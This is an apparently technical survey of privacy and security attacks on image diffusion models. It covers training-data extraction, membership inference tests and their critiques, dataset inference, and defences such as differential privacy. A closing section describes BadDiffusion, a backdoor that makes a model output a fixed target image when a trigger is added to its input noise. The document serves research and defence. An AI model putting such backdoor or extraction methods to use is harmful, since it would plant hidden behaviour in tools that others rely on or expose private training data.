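Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recover memorized images without using captions. They add a large amount of noise to an image, denoise it without a prompt, and repeat this for up to 10,000 cycles. The image usually keeps changing, but sometimes it settles on a memorized one. One run on Stable Diffusion v1.4 stayed for more than 2,000 cycles on an image of a room with a yellow chair, a template that online shops use to display different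 artworks. The attacker has to control the sampler but doesn't need to read the weights.

Personalized models are also targets because their owners fine-tune them on a few pictures and often post them online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) recovers fine-tuning images from these models by using the differences between the fine-tuned model and the original.

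### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest membership test uses the training loss. The tester adds noise to a picture, measures the denoiser's error, and classifies the picture as a member if the error is below a fixed threshold. This test can fail because some pictures are harder to denoise than others. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* that a complicated member can have a higher loss than a simple non-member.

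The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, judges each picture by its own standard. It relies on shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target:

1. Train several shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have seen the picture x and others haven't.
2. Measure the loss on x under every shadow model and sort the results into two groups, "in" and "out".
3. Fit a bell curve to each group, with means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out.
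4. Measure the target model's loss on x, written l*, and compare how well the two curves explain it:

Λ = N(l*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(l*; μ_out, σ_out²)

N is the height of the bell curve at l*. In the basic version, the attack labels a picture a member if the ratio is above 1, and a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms. Suppose the losses average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.002 for models that saw the picture, and 0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.003 for those that didn't. If the target's loss is 0.021, the ratio is about 5.3, so the loss fits the "in" curve about five times better than the "out" curve. For a busier picture, both curves might be centered above 0.04, and a loss of 0.040 could point to membership just as strongly.

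A diffusion model's loss on a picture depends on the denoising step and the random noise. Denoising is easy for any picture with very little noise and hard for any picture that is almost pure noise. Nasr and colleagues found that steps 50 to 300 out of 1,000 best separated members from non-members. At step 100, LiRA found 71% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best attacks on image classifiers find less than 20%. Averaging the loss over several noise draws and over mirrored copies of the picture helped most at strict thresholds, raising the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 7% to 44%.

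These results required 16 diffusion models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, so each bell curve was fitted to only about eight losses. For classifiers, which take less compute to train, a common setup uses 256 shadow models, half trained with the picture and half without it, as in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024). Nasr and colleagues estimate that training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so almost no one can run LiRA against Stable Diffusion.

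Some variants need less computation. Offline LiRA, which *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also examines, trains only "out" models and tests whether the target's response would be unusual for a non-member. The attacker can therefore test a new picture without training new models on it. Pang and colleagues train a classifier on the model's gradients instead of its loss. They report success rates near 100% with fewer shadow models, but their attack requires the target's weights. Other tests use no shadow models.

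A developer auditing a model has an easier option because they control the training data. Nasr and colleagues added pictures of random noise, called canaries, to a training set and later measured how much the model had learned about them. This takes only one training run. Some canaries reached the maximum score on the researchers' scale after two insertions.

Shadow models also help an attacker who has part of a picture. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had the target model fill in each one 5,000 times. They ranked the results by the target's loss divided by the loss of a shadow model that hadn't been trained on the picture. The ten best reconstructions were much closer to the original when the target had been trained on it than when it hadn't.

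### What a positive result is worth

Half of the pictures tested in the CIFAR-10 experiment were members, but members may be far rarer in a large archive. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is a member and the archive holds 100,000 pictures. It then contains 100 members and 99,900 non-members. A test that finds 70% of members at a 1% false-positive rate flags 70 members and 999 non-members:

70 / (70 + 999) ≈ 6.5%

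So about 14 of every 15 flagged pictures weren't in the training set. The stricter setting, which finds 44% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, flags 44 members and about 100 non-members, so about 31% of its flagged pictures are members. If an artist has good reason to suspect a particular model, the artist's pictures are more likely to be members, and a flag is more reliable. If half of them are members, nearly 99% of the flags at the first setting are correct.

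### Duplicates

Duplication makes extraction easier but membership inference harder. The CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for LiRA to classify as members or non-members were all duplicates. If one copy is in the training set and the other is not, it is unclear whether the image counts as a member. The easiest images to classify were visually unlike any others in the set.

Removing duplicates from the training data is an obvious defense against extraction. When Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of recovered images fell from 1,280 to 986. They describe retraining one model, whereas the 1,280 images came from 16, so the two counts may not be directly comparable. They expected deduplication to help more with models such as Stable Diffusion, where memorization followed duplication more closely.

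Removing duplicates from the training data does not always prevent extraction. Webster extracted "template verbatims", in which most of a training image is reproduced intact while some part varies, from newer systems including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some of these systems were trained on deduplicated data. The shop template with the yellow chair suggests how near-copies can remain. Each seller's version shows a different artwork in the same room, so a filter that compares whole images may keep hundreds of them, and the model still learns the room they share.

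### Detecting memorized prompts

The operator of an image service can look for memorization while an image is forming. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from the same observation as the extraction attack: a memorized prompt leads to the same picture whatever the starting noise. The text must then be pulling unusually hard on the denoiser. They measure that pull as the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt:

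d = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, e_p) − ε_θ(x_t, e_∅)‖

Here e_p is the encoding of the prompt, e_∅ is the encoding of an empty prompt, and T is the number of steps. A large d suggests memorization. Classifier-free guidance already computes both predictions, so the measurement adds almost no computation.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 500 memorized prompts that Webster had found and 2,000 that they assumed were not memorized. After one denoising step on one image, which took 0.2 seconds, the test found 76% of the memorized prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A search for repeats among 16 finished images, using a similarity measure better suited to copies than pixel distance, found 52% in about 40 seconds. With 32 images and ten steps, the new test found 98.8%.

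The gradient of d also shows which words cause the memorization, sometimes trivial words or symbols. A service can then ask the user to rephrase, or automatically adjust the prompt's encoding until it pushes the model less strongly towards the memorized image. Both methods are more precise than banning words. Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent copies of a famous copyrighted photograph, but other prompts could still produce it. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) instead steers the denoising process away from the training picture and towards a different one that still fits the prompt.

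Evidence for detection comes from a narrow range of prompts and models. *Broken Memories* (2026) still tests on a set of 500 memorized prompts and on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave these defences out, as with the safety filter.

### Why models generalize before they memorize

A network that perfectly minimized the training loss on a finite dataset would reproduce only training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain why this rarely happens by distinguishing two points in training: τ_gen, when the model begins to produce good new images, and τ_mem, when it begins to copy.

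They trained small U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 grey portraits of 32 by 32 pixels. An output counted as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began much later for larger datasets, at roughly 300 steps per training picture:

τ_mem ≈ 300 n

With 1,000 training images, copying would start around step 300,000, and with 10,000, around step 3 million. A developer who stops training after the generated images become good but before copying starts avoids the copies, and that window widens as the dataset grows.

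The delay remained when every training step used the whole dataset, so it can't be explained by the model seeing each picture less often when the dataset is larger. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to networks learning smooth patterns first. The broad structure that all portraits share is smooth, while the function that would reproduce each individual portrait has sharp local features that take far longer to fit. They derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network. Wider networks reached both moments sooner.

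The theory also helps explain why membership tests succeed on many more pictures than extraction does. In the experiments, the loss on training pictures fell below the loss on new ones well before the model produced any copies, and membership tests use that gap. Nasr and colleagues saw it grow on CIFAR-10, where, at a 1% false-positive rate, LiRA found 5% of members after the model had processed 5 million training examples and 99% after 102 million. Stopping training before copies appear therefore doesn't guarantee that membership stays hidden.

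Bonnaire and colleagues used models with 1 to 16 million weights, compared with 890 million in Stable Diffusion, and mostly trained them with a simpler algorithm than developers use. Their rule also describes a dataset as a whole, so it doesn't predict when a model will memorize one picture that appears hundreds of times.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead of a tendency. It limits how much any one training example can affect the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results, a private training procedure A must satisfy:

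P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 1, one example can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak, although actual attacks may achieve much less than it allows.

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a length C, then adds random noise to the batch:

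ĝ = (1/B) Σ_i clip_C(g_i) + (σC/B) ξ

Here g_i is the gradient for example i, B the batch size, σ the noise level and ξ a random draw. If C is 1, a picture whose gradient has length 5 contributes a fifth of what it otherwise would.

When Nasr and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, training diverged every time, even at ε of about 50. Clipping alone or noise alone also made it fail, and they left the cause to later work. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, give several reasons why diffusion models are hard to train with DP-SGD. They need many more training steps than classifiers (800,000 versus fewer than 80,000 in one CIFAR-10 comparison). Their loss already varies with the random noise and timestep, and DP-SGD adds more variation. Each run also takes a lot of compute, so it is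 hard to search for settings that work.

Private training from scratch produced poor images. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022) reached an FID of 97.7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues lowered this to 9.8 by pre-training on public ImageNet images and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. They also used very large batches, which dilute the added noise, and averaged each image's gradient over up to 128 altered copies and noise levels before clipping it. A classifier trained only on the synthetic images reached 88.0% accuracy, up from 51.0% for the previous best method. The privacy guarantee covers the fine-tuning images but not the ImageNet ones.

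Image quality still suffers under strict privacy budgets. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), a model trained on 3 million bedroom pictures at ε = 0.5 produced severely distorted colours. A looser guarantee, which treats a blurred version of each picture as public, gave sharp images with an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces DP-SGD with another mechanism. On three small datasets, classifiers trained on its synthetic images were more accurate on average than those trained on images from DP-SGD models, at every budget from ε = 3 to 10. None of these experiments involved privately pre-training a text-to-image model on the scale of Stable Diffusion.

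Even if differentially private training succeeded, it would protect duplicated images less well. The guarantee applies to datasets that differ in one example. For an image with 100 copies, the exponent in the bound grows from ε to 100ε, so a developer would still have to remove duplicates before training.

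## SecMI and CopyMark: membership tests on small and large models

SecMI is a membership test that runs the target model's denoiser about a dozen times per picture and, unlike the likelihood-ratio attack, needs no shadow models. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* and reported strong results on small models and weaker but still useful ones on Stable Diffusion. A year later, the CopyMark benchmark showed that the Stable Diffusion result was due more to the choice of test pictures than to membership.

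### SecMI's step forward and back

The plain loss test adds random noise, so its score changes with every draw. SecMI removes this randomness by running the deterministic DDIM sampler in both directions. At any step t, the predicted noise gives a predicted clean image:

x̂_0(x_t) = (x_t − sqrt(1 − ā_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / sqrt(ā_t)

To go one step forward, the sampler mixes this clean image with the same predicted noise at the next noise level:

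x_(t+1) = sqrt(ā_(t+1)) x̂_0(x_t) + sqrt(1 − ā_(t+1)) ε_θ(x_t, t)

To go back, it runs the denoiser on x_(t+1) and mixes the new predictions at level t, which gives an image x′_t. SecMI's score, called the t-error, is the distance between the starting point and the return point:

t-error = ‖x′_t − x_t‖²

Substituting the equations into one another shows what the score depends on:

x′_t − x_t = k_t (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_(t+1), t+1))

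The number k_t comes from the noise schedule and is the same for every picture. If the denoiser predicts −0.40 for a pixel at both levels, the pixel returns to its starting value. If it predicts −0.40 and then −0.30, the pixel ends up 0.1 k_t away from that value. A denoiser's predictions tend to be more consistent on pictures it trained on, so SecMI classifies a picture as a member when the t-error is below a threshold.

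Duan and colleagues measured the error at step 100 of 1,000. They reached that step in ten jumps, then took one more step forward and back, using 12 denoiser runs in all. Any step from 50 to 150 worked about as well. A second version of SecMI feeds the error at each pixel to a small neural network, which the tester must train on pictures whose membership is already known.

Both versions are grey-box tests, in which the tester submits a noisy image and a step number and reads the predicted noise. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that commercial services rarely expose these intermediate results.

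The SecMI experiment used a small model trained on half of CIFAR-10, with the other half as non-members. The threshold version reached an AUC of 0.88 and found 9.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The neural-network version reached an AUC of 0.95 and found 38% of members at the same rate. Most older tests, designed for other kinds of generative model, did barely better than guessing.

The SecMI test on Stable Diffusion used 2,500 images from the model's LAION training data as members and 2,500 from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photos, as non-members. On version 1.4, SecMI had an AUC of 0.71 and found 18.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Some of the members may never have been used in training, because training had not completed one pass through the LAION data.

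### Fewer queries with PIA, and captions with CLiD

Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, cut the 12 denoiser runs to two. Their test, PIA, first runs the denoiser on the clean picture at step 0. It then adds the resulting noise prediction to the picture at the strength of step t and checks whether the denoiser recovers it:

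R = ‖ε_θ(x_0, 0) − ε_θ( sqrt(ā_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − ā_t) ε_θ(x_0, 0), t )‖

A low R indicates a member. PIA needs the same access as SecMI. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* that the plain loss test, SecMI and PIA are versions of one general formula, which may explain why they tend to succeed and fail together.

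On CIFAR-10, PIA's AUC was almost the same as SecMI's (0.885 compared with 0.881), but PIA found more members at a 1% false-positive rate (13.7% compared with 9.1%). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, again with LAION members and MS-COCO non-members, PIA reached an AUC of 0.705 and found 18.1% of members.

When Kong and colleagues left out the captions in their Stable Diffusion tests, PIA's AUC rose to 0.739, and SecMI's rose from 0.691 to 0.716. This seems odd, because removing text that the model trained on should make members harder to recognize. In Duan and colleagues' test on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MS-COCO, it did, and SecMI's AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.720. The rise in Kong and colleagues' results suggests that their tests were detecting something other than whether the model had trained on an image.

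CLiD, which Zhai and colleagues published in 2024, uses the caption as its main source of evidence. It measures how much the picture's own caption c_0 helps the denoiser, compared with a shortened or empty caption c:

D = E[ ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖² − ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c_0) − ε‖² ]

Suppose a member image has a loss of 0.030 with an empty caption and 0.024 with its real one, a gap of 0.006. A non-member whose caption describes it equally well might have losses of 0.030 and 0.028, a gap of only 0.002. CLiD combines several such gaps with the ordinary loss. The tester needs the original caption and access to the denoiser's predictions.

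CLiD's scores vary a lot between studies. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (Joseph and Hoshen, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 for CLiD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 models fine-tuned on three captioned collections (Pokémon pictures, MS-COCO and Flickr). *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.70 to 0.75 for the threshold version of CLiD, using the same base model and sources. The two groups trained their models separately and implemented CLiD differently, so a score on fine-tuned data depends heavily on how the researchers trained the model.

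### CopyMark's two objections

Liang and You (2024) argue in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* that earlier evaluations made membership inference too easy in two ways.

Their first objection is over-training. Researchers usually train small diffusion models for hundreds or thousands of passes through the same pictures, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 went through about 600 million pictures roughly once. Repetition lowers the loss on members and makes them easier to detect. In an extreme case, Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, found 100% of members at a 0.01% false-positive rate, but detection became harder as the training set grew.

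The CIFAR-10 results are valid despite this objection. The members and non-members were random halves of one collection, so the tests were detecting membership. But the results apply to models trained on each picture many times, which is also common in fine-tuning.

The second objection is dataset shift, meaning that members and non-members come from visibly different collections. MS-COCO consists of everyday photographs, while LAION also contains product shots, posters and digital art. A test that separates the two may be detecting only this difference in appearance.

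To measure this shift, Liang and You trained an ordinary image classifier to separate members from non-members without using the diffusion model. If the two groups were alike, this "blind" classifier would do no better than chance on new pictures.

They used five setups:

- a latent diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ portraits, with non-members from FFHQ, another portrait collection. This setup has both faults.
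- Stable Diffusion 1.5, with members from LAION and non-members from MS-COCO. This has dataset shift but no over-training.
- Stable Diffusion 1.5 again, with both groups from LAION. The non-members follow LAION-mi, a benchmark by Dubiński and colleagues, and come from a part of LAION that the model didn't train on.
- CommonCanvas-XL, a model trained on openly licensed pictures, with non-members from MS-COCO. Liang and You call the shift here minor.
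- Kohaku-XL, a model fine-tuned for one pass on 5.2 million comic images, with non-members from the unused part of the same collection.

For each setup, CopyMark chose thresholds on a first set of 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, then applied them to a second set of 5,000 pictures. The table gives the AUC of three membership tests on the first set. The third test, PFAMI, measures how the loss changes when the picture is cropped. The last column shows the share of members and of non-members in the second set that the blind classifier labelled as members.

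| Members and non-members | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ and FFHQ | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.917 | 99.3% and 0.9% |
| LAION and MS-COCO | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.587 | 90.0% and 11.6% |
| LAION and LAION | 0.523 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 45.9% and 39.4% |
| CommonCatalog and MS-COCO (CommonCanvas-XL) | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.503 | 88.0% and 15.6% |
| HakuBooru, used and unused parts (Kohaku-XL) | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.498 | 42.0% and 30.6% |

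The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because the model stays the same and only the test pictures change. With MS-COCO non-members, SecMI and PIA had AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.76 (Liang and You's text and table differ on which score belongs to which test). With LAION non-members, both AUCs fell almost to chance. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of members the tests found dropped from about 30% to 1.3%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

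The blind classifier's results also show that members and non-members differ more in the new setups than Liang and You suggest. In the CommonCanvas-XL setup, the classifier flagged 88.0% of members and only 15.6% of non-members, which is a large shift. Liang and You report no shift for Kohaku-XL, but the classifier flagged 42.0% of members and 30.6% of non-members there, a gap far too wide to be sampling error with 2,500 pictures in each group. SecMI and PIA still scored close to 0.5 despite these differences.

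White-box access helped somewhat. A classifier trained on the model's gradients labelled 70.2% of LAION members and 27.0% of LAION non-members as members, which is clearly better than the blind classifier. But Liang and You had set the threshold to allow a false-positive rate of 1%, so a tester who trusted that setting would have made 27 times as many false accusations as expected.

Liang and You attribute the failure of the loss-based tests to the single pass through the data. One pass lowers the loss on each picture only slightly, and the loss can vary more than that between random draws of noise.

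CopyMark's result concerns typical images. The 350,000 most-duplicated images that Carlini and colleagues used for extraction were a tiny fraction of Stable Diffusion's training set, so a random sample of 2,500 would contain a handful at most. A test could therefore work well on heavily duplicated images and still look useless in CopyMark.

### SD-MIA's changed captions

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, vary the caption instead of the image. They argue that a small change to a picture has almost disappeared by the time the encoder has compressed it and the sampler has added noise, whereas the text steers every denoising step. Their test, SD-MIA, requires only finished images:

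1. A language model rewrites the caption in three ways, changing the wording, the artistic style or the subject.
2. The image model draws ten pictures from each rewritten caption.
3. CLIP scores how closely each result, together with an automatic description of it, matches the suspect picture.
4. The tester averages the best scores and subtracts the corresponding score for the original caption.

If the model learned a strong link between a caption and a picture during training, similar captions should still produce similar pictures. A drop in the score from 0.80 to 0.78 would therefore suggest membership, while a drop to 0.70 would suggest non-membership.

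On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LAION-mi, SD-MIA reached an AUC of 0.662. It did clearly better than the older tests but still found only 15.8% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Cha and colleagues later measured a lower AUC, 0.571, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, after matching members and non-members by CLIP's score for how well each caption fitted its image. SD-MIA also relies on CLIP, so the matching may have removed an advantage unrelated to training.

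Cha and colleagues' own test, LoFIT, uses the denoiser's predictions under several captions. Let r be the prediction error with the original caption, and δ the change in the prediction when another caption replaces it. The score is the average of

v = ⟨r, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖

over many captions, noise levels and noise draws. A negative v means that moving slightly towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. For example, if r is (0.3, 0.4) and δ is (−0.1, 0), v is −0.3. Training should already have removed most such easy improvements for a member, so members tend to score higher.

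Three groups have now tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on LAION members and non-members, with these AUCs:

| Test | Liang and You | Qi and colleagues | Cha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.523 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| PIA | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.521 |
| CLiD, threshold version where specified | Not tested | 0.519 | 0.557 |
| SD-MIA | Not tested | 0.659 | 0.571 |
| LoFIT | Not tested | Not tested | 0.602 |

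The groups agree that SecMI and PIA barely work here. Each of the two newer tests got its highest score in its own developers' study, and nobody else has yet confirmed LoFIT's result. LoFIT also needed 384 denoiser runs per picture.

### Members of a secret training set

Qi and colleagues also report that SD-MIA works on DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Nobody outside the companies knows what these models were trained on, so the researchers treated pictures from LAION-2B as members and Flickr pictures released after 1 January 2025 as non-members.

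The non-member labels are reasonable, since a model can't have trained on a picture that didn't exist yet. The member labels are an assumption, because a company may have used only some of LAION-2B, or none of it. A test that separates the two groups may have detected training, or the difference between older web images and recent Flickr photographs.

Qi and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by filtering the pictures so that the groups had similar CLIP encodings. A simple classifier then separated the groups with only 51.8% accuracy. But CLIP mostly captures what a picture shows, so the groups could still differ in sharpness, compression or caption style.

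Their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which use the same two groups, suggest that such a difference remains. SecMI's AUC was 0.347 and the plain loss test's was 0.421, while a test that detects nothing should score about 0.5. SecMI tended to rate the Flickr pictures as more member-like than the LAION pictures, and reversing its answers would give 0.653, almost as high as SD-MIA's 0.669. Training on the LAION pictures should push the score the other way, so the Flickr pictures were most likely easier to denoise. The results on closed models therefore can't show that SD-MIA detects membership in them.

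### DIME and calibration for difficult pictures

Two other recent methods made large gains on models trained repeatedly on the same pictures. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) starts from the mathematically optimal denoiser for a finite training set. Given a noisy picture, this denoiser estimates the original as a weighted average of the training pictures, with the most weight on the closest ones. If a member is far from the other training pictures and has little noise added, nearly all the weight falls on the member itself.

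The average can also look right by accident. If the training set contains only the numbers −1 and 1, the average for a candidate value of 0 is exactly 0, although 0 was never in the set. DIME therefore adds a measure of how widely the contributing training examples are spread:

DIME = cos φ · B² + sin φ · V

B is the size of the denoiser's noise prediction, which measures how far the average lies from the candidate. V estimates the spread from how the prediction changes when the tester perturbs the candidate slightly. The angle φ sets the balance between B and V, and the tester chooses it using pictures whose membership is known.

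DIME found 30.9% of CIFAR-10 members at a 1% false-positive rate with two denoiser runs, and 50.8% with 31. Four of the five models in the main tests were small networks that generated 32 by 32 pixel images. The fifth was a larger ImageNet model, on which DIME reached an AUC of 0.925 with two runs. The non-members in that test came from ImageNetV2, a later collection built to resemble ImageNet, so CopyMark's second objection may apply. Do and Alabi didn't test a text-to-image model.

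Joseph and Hoshen instead correct for the fact that some pictures are harder to denoise than others. They assume that difficulty multiplies a picture's loss by about the same factor at nearby noise levels, while memorization lowers the loss most in the middle of a certain range. Their score compares the logarithm of the loss, ℓ, at a middle level with its average at two outer levels:

r = ℓ(middle) − ½ (ℓ(lower) + ℓ(upper))

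An easy picture might have losses of 0.02 and 0.08 at the outer levels and 0.032 at the middle level. The geometric mean of the outer losses is 0.04, so the score is ln(0.032 / 0.04), or about −0.22. A harder picture with losses ten times as large (0.2, 0.8 and 0.32) gets the same score.

This method found 62.3% of members on CIFAR-10, about twice as many as the best earlier test in the comparison, though the model had trained for about 4,000 passes over its data. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on MS-COCO, it found 29.2% of members without using captions. The main experiments cover small models and fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, and none tests Stable Diffusion's original training data.

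Testing membership is very easy if the tester also has the model from before fine-tuning. Joseph and Hoshen subtracted a picture's log-loss under the original model from its log-loss under the fine-tuned one. With one run of each model, this method found 96.6% of MS-COCO members at a 1% false-positive rate. People who publish fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion often name the version they started from, so a tester can usually download both.

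### Membership as evidence of training use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an artist can't use a membership test to prove to a court that a large commercial model was trained on their painting, however good the test becomes.

To be convincing, the artist must show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the company hadn't used the painting. The relevant false-positive rate is

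FPR = P[ the test flags x | the model trained on everything except x ]

Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model many times without the painting x. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and even if they knew both, they wouldn't have the computing power.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other pictures that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. Suppose a model trained without the disputed picture would still, by chance, have a very low loss on it half the time, but would always have a high loss on the other unseen pictures. The test would never flag those other pictures, so its false-positive rate would appear to be zero, even though the real rate for the disputed picture would be 50%.

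Dataset shift makes the problem worse. Testers often choose non-members from material that appeared after the company collected its training data, and newer material differs from older material in many ways. They can try to select non-members that resemble the members more closely, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting test has little power and applies to few cases.

Liang and You argue that legally proving copying requires showing substantial similarity between the model's output and the original work, while a membership test gives only a yes or no.

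Zhang and colleagues propose three forms of evidence that avoid the problem. One is extraction, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long or detailed work by chance. Another is a watermark that the owner adds before publication and can later test for. The third is a random canary. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Afterwards, it would rank the model's loss on the real number against its losses on all the numbers it could have chosen. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other, so

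FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possibilities and k is the lowest rank that counts as a positive result. With a billion possible numbers and k = 10, the false-positive rate is at most one in 100 million. Nobody has to retrain the model or find matching non-members. But the owner has to make the random choice before publication, which doesn't help with pictures that are already online.

### Testing a whole collection

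Dataset inference partly addresses the weakness of single-picture tests by testing a whole collection, since a weak signal can become clear across many pictures. The owner compares the collection's scores with those of similar pictures that the model hasn't seen. CDI (Copyrighted Data Identification) applies this idea to diffusion models.

If members' and non-members' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.66 means the average member scores about 0.58 standard deviations higher than the average non-member. Averaging the scores of 30 pictures would shrink the spread by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, so the gap would grow to 3.2 standard deviations and the AUC to about 0.99. When Qi and colleagues combined SD-MIA's scores over sets of 30 pictures, following CDI's method, the AUC exceeded 0.95.

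Averaging removes random error, but it also magnifies any consistent difference between the collections, even one unrelated to training. Suppose a model never trained on either collection, but one is slightly easier to denoise, which gives an AUC of 0.55. By the same calculation, sets of 300 pictures would produce an AUC of about 0.98, which would wrongly look like strong evidence of training.

Dataset inference therefore depends on a valid comparison set. An artist could use unpublished works from the same period, as a writer could use unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a work can change the rest of the training data. If a painting becomes popular, other people may post photographs of it or imitate it. A model trained on those images could then denoise the painting better than an unpublished one, even if it never trained on the artist's own file.

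This objection matters more for a widely copied illustrator, who would find it hard to separate direct use of their work from indirect influence. A photographer who had randomly divided thousands of obscure pictures into published and unpublished halves would have a much stronger case, but few people plan their archives this way.

### Splitting the data and changing the training

Defences against membership tests aim to make a model respond the same way to members and non-members. *Dual-Model Defense* (2024) trains two models on disjoint parts of the training data. Each picture is a non-member for one of them, which provides an example of how a model behaves without having trained on that picture.

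Splitting the data between two models may make each one reveal more about its own members than a single model trained on everything would. Kong and colleagues found that PIA worked better on models trained on fewer pictures, and Hu and Pang observed the same pattern with their tests. The defence works best if outsiders can't query the two models separately, so it suits an online service better than a public release.

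Developers can also make it harder for a model to memorize exact training images by mirroring them at random during training, a common practice. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, SecMI's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.88 with mirroring and apparently 0.96 without it. (Their table gives 0.964 as the accuracy and 0.912 as the AUC, but an accuracy that high would require a higher AUC, so the two are probably swapped.) Blanking out parts of the training images made almost no difference, and a stronger mix of alterations left the generated images badly distorted.

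Stopping fine-tuning early also reduces memorization, but it is hard to know when to stop. Cha and colleagues found that LoFIT could distinguish members from non-members early in fine-tuning, when the plain loss test was still close to chance. A developer who checked only the loss could wrongly conclude that the model was safe to publish.

Keeping the captions secret offers limited protection. When Duan and colleagues replaced the original MS-COCO captions with automatically generated ones, SecMI's AUC on the fine-tuned model fell only from 0.875 to 0.820.

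Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that limits every possible test, including future ones. Do and Alabi show that, at any false-positive rate, the share of members a test finds satisfies

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At a 1% false-positive rate, the limit is about 2.7% for ε = 1 and 55% for ε = 4. For ε = 10 the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Do and Alabi trained models on 1,000 CelebA portraits with DP-SGD and ran five membership tests on them, including SecMI, PIA and DIME. Without DP-SGD, the AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. With it, they fell to between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, at all three privacy settings, even ε = 10. The scores don't measure whether the models trained with DP-SGD could still generate convincing faces. Duan and colleagues' model failed to train properly with DP-SGD, and Hu and Pang found that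 it weakened their tests but severely reduced the model's usefulness.

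## BadDiffusion: a backdoor in the denoising process

Unlike someone running a membership test, a backdoor attacker builds the model or alters a published one, then waits for other people to use it. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, hid a backdoor in the denoiser and called the method BadDiffusion. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) counts it among the first such attacks on models that take no prompt. In one example, the altered model generates new faces from ordinary noise, but if someone adds a picture of eyeglasses to the starting noise, it generates the same picture of a cat every time, which stands in for an offensive or illegal image.

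### Training on two noising processes

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker can stamp a trigger on some training pictures and change their labels. A diffusion model that takes no prompt has no labels to change, and its only input is noise. The attacker therefore has to train the denoiser to turn noise containing the trigger into the target picture.

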